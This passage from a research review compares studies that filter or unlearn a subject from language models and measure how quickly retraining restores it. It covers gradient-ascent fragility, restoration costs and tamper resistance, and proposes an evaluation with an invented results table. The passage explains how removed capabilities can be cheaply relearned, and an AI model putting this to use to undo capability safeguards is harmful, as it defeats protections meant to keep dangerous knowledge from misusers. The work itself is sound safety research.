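| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | 315 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | Caught up |
| Marosi and Antal, capitals | 3.4 billion | 18–30 million | 0.5–0.9% | Reached the target |
| Marosi and Antal, Rust | 3.9 billion | 500 million | 13% | Compiled 37% of programs, against 41% |

The share of pretraining tokens used in retraining cannot by itself explain why one model recovered and the other did not. By that measure, the model that resisted received the least retraining, as Marosi and Antal suggest when they compare their 13% with the 0.055%. But the shares differ so widely mainly because the pretraining runs differ in size. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 times as many tokens as it took to close half of the Rust gap, and all of their text was on the subject.

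The length of pretraining also affects how much a filtered model has to catch up on. The unfiltered model in the Rust experiment had trained on fewer than nine million tokens of Rust, and less than half of its programs compiled. The unfiltered model in the biology experiment had trained on about 140 times as much text overall and had presumably learned far more of the subject. Closing half of a gap is also easier than closing all of it.

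The studies also used different tests. Rathi and Radford retrained their models until they predicted medical text as well as unfiltered models did, and a model can improve at that by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical articles. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models about specific facts. Retraining text helps a model answer such questions only if it contains the facts or enough information to work them out.

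Subjects also differ in how much a model can learn about them from other data. Rust shares a lot with other programming languages, and a model can learn most of what a chess player needs in check from games without check. Models seem to learn less about viral proteins from other data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly at those families, which suggests that models have to learn each family largely from its own sequences. A collection of specialised biological facts may be more like viral proteins than Rust in this respect.

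The training settings may also have contributed. O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002, while the Rust model continued at its pretraining rate, 13 times as high. Rathi and Radford tried several rates for each model and kept the one that worked fastest. O'Brien and colleagues' models might have recovered more at a higher rate.

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "resistant." O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with safeguards that fail more than ten times sooner, and by that standard it is very durable. Maiwald and colleagues instead consider the price of undoing it. They estimate that one of the 10,000-step retraining runs cost about $50, assuming suitable text is already available, and conclude that someone with modest resources could afford it.

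### Does filtering last longer in larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. In the protein experiment, the two smallest models caught up within 0.04% of the pretraining tokens. For one group of viral proteins that recovered slowly, a 150-million-parameter model needed 0.08% to 0.12%, a 650-million-parameter model needed about 0.3%, and the largest model needed 0.25% to 0.42%.

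Much of the conflict comes from the denominator, which is the amount of training data. Rathi and Radford followed the common practice of training larger models on more text. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, their largest model would have trained on 30 times as much text as their smallest. Its share would be 30 times smaller even if both needed the same number of medical tokens to catch up. The protein models all trained on the same amount of data, so their shares rise whenever the number of retraining tokens does.

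Model size also has two opposing effects on that number. Larger protein models learned more from each step of retraining, but they had a wider gap to close. Removing viral proteins raised the prediction error on those proteins by 0.006 nats in the smallest model and 0.173 in the largest, mainly because the unfiltered models improved so much with size. The wider gap outweighed the faster learning. In chess, Marosi and Antal also found that the gap widened as models progressed, but the training needed to reach a fixed level of skill fell. Whether a better model needs less training to recover a missing subject therefore depends on whether the goal is to reach a fixed standard or to match an unfiltered model.

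### Memory in a suppressed model

The filtered models had seen little or none of the material before, so they were mostly learning it for the first time. Their recovery shows how fast a capable model can improve on a subject it has hardly seen. A model that regains a forgotten subject within 0.2% or 0.4% of its pretraining tokens may therefore not have retained any knowledge of it.

Rathi and Radford also retrained a model that had learned medicine and then had that knowledge suppressed, which allows a direct estimate of the savings. The suppression scrambled the model's internal activity on medical text. The suppressed model began with a much higher prediction error on medicine than any filtered model, yet it caught up with the unfiltered model sooner. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as the suppressed model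 did. The model that received medical tokens as input but was not trained on them needed 3 times as many, and the one whose medical tokens had been blanked out needed 13 times as many.

The suppressed model's savings are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.92 when measured against the three filtered models. The scores differ because the filtered models had learned different amounts of medicine. Dropping whole documents leaves stray medical sentences in the remaining text that a model can learn from, whereas blanking out individual tokens removes most of them. The less medicine the comparison model has learned, the more of the suppressed model's recovery counts as memory, so a savings score for a real subject means little without a description of the comparison model's training data.

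## What recovery curves show about models continued on filtered text

Training a language model from scratch on filtered text takes a lot of computation. O'Brien and colleagues put one run, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, at about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Researchers who want to study a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may therefore take a finished model and continue its pretraining on text with that subject removed. At the same computation per token, continuing for 50 billion tokens would take about 9% as many operations.

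If a model continued on filtered text fails a test on the filtered subject, it may have lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. Retraining can help tell which, if a model never exposed to the subject goes through the same retraining.

### Three skills and several ways to remove them

Marosi and Antal took chess models of 9.7 to 163 million parameters that had learned to get out of check, and removed the skill in two ways. In withdrawal, they trained the model for another 8 or 64 million tokens but excluded replies to check from the loss. In unlearning, they either used gradient ascent on those replies or scrambled the model's internal activity in those positions. They compared each model with one of the same size and similar background loss that had never been trained to predict the replies.

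They then included the replies in the loss again. To compare the models from the same starting score, they counted each never-taught model's tokens from the point where it reached its partner's starting score. The never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as their partners to give legal moves a total probability of 60%, which corresponds to savings of 0.80 to 0.95. The comparison covers only 26 of the 52 models that had lost the skill, because the other 26 were already at 60% when the replies returned.

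The chess range combines withdrawal and unlearning, but unlearning by gradient ascent was especially fragile. Marosi and Antal briefly trained every model without the replies before returning them. Within 12 steps, the models unlearned by gradient ascent again put 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal moves rather than moves that leave the king in danger. In the never-taught models, this share changed by less than three percentage points.

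The methods gave different results for molecules. In the notation these models learned, the same digit marks the atoms where a ring opens and closes. The score is the probability that the model gives the correct closing digit, which was 0.86 to 0.91 before removal. For grammar, the score is how strongly a language model prefers the right form of a verb, such as "is" or "are", with 0.50 equal to chance. The last column shows the number of tokens the never-taught models needed divided by the number the previously taught models needed, starting from the same score.

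| Skill and method of removal | Score after removal | Score of never-taught models | Tokens needed by never-taught models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closing a ring, withdrawal | 0.01–0.04 | 0.002 or less | 5.6–7.9 times |
| Closing a ring, gradient ascent | 0.16–0.47 | 0.002 or less | 5.2–10.7 times |
| Closing a ring, scrambled activity | 0.09–0.14 | 0.002 or less | 3.7–6.5 times |
| Verb agreement, withdrawal | 0.65–0.74 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.8–2.7 times, both methods |
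| Verb agreement, gradient ascent | 0.61–0.70 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.8–2.7 times, both methods |

The first row is the closest to continued pretraining on filtered text. Withdrawal took up only the last sixth or seventh of training, yet it lowered the score almost to that of a model that had never learned to close a ring. Anyone who tested these models would have concluded that the skill was gone, but they regained it within one to three updates. With so few updates, each ratio is accurate only to a factor of about 1.5, but even the lowest would still be well above 1.

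Across the three methods, the molecule models relearned about 4 to 11 times as fast as never-taught models learned. The advantage for verb agreement was much smaller, and in some cases the never-taught model learned faster. The main reason is that the models had kept much of the skill. After withdrawal for about the last 29% of training, they were still 43% to 69% of the way from the never-taught score to the target of 0.85. The never-taught model needed a good deal of practice to match their starting scores before the count began, so the comparison covers only the final stretch. It also includes only seven pairs, because five unlearned models had already reached the target. The small ratio therefore doesn't show that withdrawal had erased the skill.

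### Withdrawing the examples and removing the text

In Marosi and Antal's withdrawal experiments, the replies to check and the closing digits stayed in the text. A chess model still benefits from understanding an escape from check when it has to predict the move that follows. Filtered text doesn't provide this practice, so the model may forget more and the savings may be smaller.

The two procedures had similar effects on models trained from scratch. When Marosi and Antal removed whole games that contained a check, the delay in learning the skill was 78% to 87% as long as when they left the same share of replies out of the loss. But these results are about learning a skill, and forgetting may work differently.

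The withdrawal runs were also short. Savings were much smaller in experiments that removed an old language completely and trained for longer. The speech models of Plantinga and colleagues relearned German in about 14% fewer steps, so the comparison model needed only 1.17 times as many. The bilingual model in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* had lost most of its advantage in French after 1,000 steps of English.

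A missing language is an extreme case, though, because most of its words disappear with it. Text without astronomy still contains English grammar, physics and many of the words that astronomers use. Savings after continued pretraining on such text could therefore be larger than for a lost language, but smaller than in the withdrawal experiments. Their size probably depends on how much of the subject's vocabulary and background remains.

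### Examples that the filter misses

Few filters catch everything. Marosi and Antal tested the effect of leftover examples with two small chess models that had kept 3% of the replies to check in their loss from the start. When the rest were added back, these models needed a quarter as much training (95% interval 0.21 to 0.31) as models at the same background loss that had kept none.

Their account of how partial training affects a skill helps to explain why so few examples matter. For a position in which the king is in check,

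odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where f is the share of replies kept, odds(1) is a fully taught model's odds of choosing a legal move over one that leaves the king in danger, and odds(0) is a never-taught model's odds. All three models must have the same background loss.

A leak that hardly affects a model early in training can make a large difference later. At a background loss of 2.8, a never-taught model's odds were about 13% of a fully taught model's, and keeping 3% of the replies raises that to 16%. Later in training, at a background loss of 1.85, the never-taught model's odds were only 1.4% of the fully taught model's, and keeping the same 3% raises that to 4.4%, about three times as high.

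In continued pretraining, examples that the filter misses also rehearse knowledge the model already has. Developers use this effect deliberately. *EvoLM* (2025), a study of how successive stages of training affect language models, finds that mixing a little of the original pretraining data into continued pretraining reduces forgetting. A filter that misses 3% of the text on a subject may accidentally reduce forgetting in the same way. The chess models don't show how strong this effect would be, because they had never fully learned the skill.

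### The missing experiment on a released model

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have continued training a released language model on text with one subject filtered out, then restored that subject and reported the recovery curve. Zhou came closest, using the openly released Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the model forgot invented facts it had only just learned.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) covers forgetting but not relearning. It compares released Qwen2.5 models with versions that their developers trained further on large collections of code or mathematics. These versions forgot a small to moderate amount of their general knowledge, with more forgetting in the mathematics versions and less in larger models. The collections were not filtered to exclude a particular subject, but the result suggests a practical difficulty, since a large model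 may keep answering questions about a removed subject through a great deal of further training.

O'Brien and colleagues have released most of what is needed for the missing experiment. They trained their models on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised material. The public collection includes the unfiltered model after the first stage, the unfiltered model after both stages, and models trained on filtered text throughout. It doesn't include a model trained on unfiltered text in the first stage and filtered text in the second. Training that model would take about 9% of the compute of a full run and would provide the last model needed for the test described below.

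### Reading the curve

A model's score before retraining is a poor guide to how quickly it recovers. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text after removing the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. They left some models as they were and applied unlearning to others after pretraining. For a third group, they added a step of gradient ascent on medical documents at regular intervals throughout pretraining. They then retrained every model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters.

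| Training before the medical articles | Extra error on medical questions | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filtered text only | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtered text, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtered text with gradient ascent throughout | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The unlearned model started with the largest error but caught up about 14 times sooner than the model suppressed throughout pretraining. Its curve fell steeply at first, then approached the curve of the model trained only on filtered text. This shape suggests that early retraining mainly undoes a recent suppression, and that the model then has to learn the subject at the usual pace.

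The third row suggests that a slow recovery curve does not always mean a model knew less. The first and third models both went without ordinary training on the same medical documents, but the third needed 20 times as many tokens. It is unlikely to have known 20 times less medicine. Training against the subject had probably made it slower to learn.

A steep start is also ambiguous, because models can show one on a skill they never had. One of Marosi and Antal's molecule models, never trained to close a ring, gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two updates after the digits returned to the training text, the probability was 0.36. The weights may need to change very little. In a chess model with 64 million parameters, a change equal to 1.5% of the overall size of the weights was enough to add the missing skill. When Marosi and Antal added the same change to later versions of the model,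 without further training, the probability of legal moves rose to between 58% and 65%.

A real advantage over a never-exposed model may also be brief. In Zhou's experiment, the learned facts' lead over the control facts was largest after about two updates and had almost disappeared by the sixteenth. Researchers who first measured performance after 50 updates would have seen almost no difference.

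How much training a model needs to recover depends on the recovery threshold and on the test. Marosi and Antal's filtered model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust after 9.4 million tokens, but it needed 40 million to close three quarters and 341 million to close nine tenths. The programs it wrote improved much later. After 126 million tokens, when the model had closed more than three quarters of the prediction gap, the share of its programs that compiled had risen only from 18% to 20%.

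A curve's final level is the weakest evidence of memory, because any capable model will learn the subject with enough retraining. A lasting gap between models may still reflect when each one learned it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that specialised text brings a benefit during early pretraining that continued pretraining doesn't replace, even when developers mix in old data. A model that first meets the subject in retraining may therefore level off below one that once knew it.

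### A test with four models

Researchers would retrain a continued model on the missing subject, alongside three comparison models, to find out what it has kept. The original model shows how much knowledge could have been lost. A copy continued on unfiltered text, for the same number of tokens and at the same learning rates, shows the effect of the extra training alone. A model never exposed to the subject shows how fast a comparable model learns it for the first time. This model should have the same background loss as the continued models, because a more advanced model learns a missing subject from less text.

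The optimiser can also make a recovery curve steep, whatever the model remembers. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If a weight has received almost no gradient for thousands of steps, as can happen to the output weights of words missing from filtered text, both averages are close to zero. Suppose the subject then returns and the weight receives the same gradient for ten steps. With common settings (0.9 for the first average and 0.999 for the second), the tenth step is about 6.5 times the learning rate, whereas a constant gradient would normally produce steps equal to the learning rate.

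Marosi and Antal avoided this by giving every model a new optimiser. They estimated the squared gradients over 20 steps without changing the weights, then raised the learning rate over 30 steps on text without the missing targets. From those 30 steps, they could also see which models recovered without further training on the skill. Training a copy for longer on text without the subject would detect slower recovery like that observed by Palit and colleagues.

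Two models that give identical answers can learn at different speeds for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Suppose a model's output depends on the product of two weights. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same product as weights of 10 and 0.1. A small step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so a model with the second pair learns about 50 times as fast. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies the same idea to attention layers, multiplying one set of weights by a number and dividing another by the same number. This doesn't change the model's answers, but it can cancel or reverse a filtered model's apparent advantage in resisting retraining.

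A control subject helps detect such differences. It should be about as hard as the missing subject but new to all four models, like the scrambled chess rule that Marosi and Antal used. If one model learns the control subject faster, it probably learns faster in general.

The table gives invented results for a test on astronomy, with a target of 60% correct answers.

| Model | Background loss | Score before retraining | Tokens to reach 60% | Tokens to learn the control subject |
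|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 2.45 | 72% | 0 | 37 million |
| Continued on unfiltered text | 2.40 | 73% | 0 | 36 million |
| Continued on filtered text | 2.40 | 31% | 4 million | 36 million |
| Never exposed | 2.40 | 28% | 20 million | 40 million |

The model continued on unfiltered text still scores 73%, so the drop to 31% comes from the missing astronomy and not from further training itself. Before correction, earlier learning saved (20 − 4) / 20 = 0.80 of the retraining. But the never-exposed model started three points lower. If it took 2 million tokens to reach 31%, it needed 18 million from that score. The continued model also learned the control subject with 10% fewer tokens, so a fairer baseline is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 million. The corrected saving is (16.2 − 4) / 16.2, or about 0.75.

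If the continued model had needed 16 million tokens instead of 4 million, the corrected saving would have been close to zero. That could mean that the model had lost the knowledge completely, or that a trace remained but suppression cancelled its benefit.

The researchers would need to repeat the test with different random seeds. Zhou had set a limit on how much two models could differ and still count as equivalent, but models with the same history and different seeds exceeded it. Seed variation could explain a difference between 14 and 16.2 million tokens, but is less likely to explain one between 4 and 16.2 million.

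Recovery also depends on the retraining text. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that fine-tuning on retained material alone can teach some of the removed material to a model that never saw it, and that relearning tends to take fewer examples when they have the same format as the unlearning data. The best safeguard is Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some facts and testing on others that are independent of them.

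### When a continued model is good enough

A corrected saving of 0.75 would refute any claim that continued pretraining had removed astronomy from the model. It would also cast doubt on experiments that require the model to be ignorant of the subject. For example, researchers might test whether a model can infer the existence of a planet from records of how other planets move. If a model continued on filtered text succeeds, it may have reasoned its way to the answer or been helped by what it once read. Its failure to name the planet before the test wouldn't rule out that help, because a model can still recognise material long after it has stopped producing it.

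For other questions, only the model's present behaviour matters. Researchers might want to know how people react to an assistant that can't answer questions about astronomy, or how well it does when the prompt supplies the missing facts. Knowledge that never affects the answers would do little harm to such a study. A continued model may also be more stable than an unlearned one. The molecule models that lost their skill through withdrawal changed by at most 0.05 during the preparatory steps and 240 further steps without the missing digits, whereas the chess models unlearned by gradient ascent recovered almost at once. The researchers should still vary their prompts and repeat the astronomy test after any fine-tuning, since either could bring the old answers back.

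Whether the savings matter depends on the purpose. If the aim is to keep a capability away from anyone who can retrain a model on 20 million tokens, neither model in the example is safe, because even the one that never saw the subject can learn it with that much training. The fivefold difference between 4 and 20 million tokens is still evidence about what the continued model contains. If the original model is public, continuing a copy on filtered text gives no protection, since people can use the original.

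### Applying the results to models filtered from scratch

A continued model usually retains at least as much knowledge of the subject as a model trained from scratch on filtered text has. It is therefore likely to overestimate that model's score and underestimate how much retraining it needs. In the invented example, someone who used the continued model to judge how long the effect of filtering lasts would predict recovery after 4 million tokens, but the model trained from scratch needs 20 million.

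The continued model's failures are therefore more informative than its successes. If it can't do a task that requires astronomy, a similar model filtered from scratch probably can't either, but the filtered model might still fail where the continued one succeeds. Likewise, slow recovery in the continued model suggests that the filtered model would take at least as long to learn astronomy, but we can infer little from fast recovery.

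Suppression can reverse the direction of the error, because long training on filtered text may make the subject's words so improbable that the continued model relearns them more slowly than a model that never learned them. Testing independent facts alongside the control subject would help reveal this.

Continued models are also likely to understate the side effects of filtering. When Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on filtered text, its error on biology questions rose by 0.44, about a third of the rise on medical questions, because it no longer had the medical text that would have helped it learn biology. A continued model learned biology before the medical text was removed, and the remaining text keeps reinforcing that knowledge. Its biology scores could stay high even if training from scratch on filtered text would lower them.

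The same problem affects comparisons between filters. In training from scratch, a filter that misses 3% of a subject can produce a very different model from one that misses nothing, as the chess models showed. In a continued model, knowledge from the original pretraining could hide most of that difference. Two filters that look equally good after continued pretraining may therefore produce quite different models when developers use them from the start.
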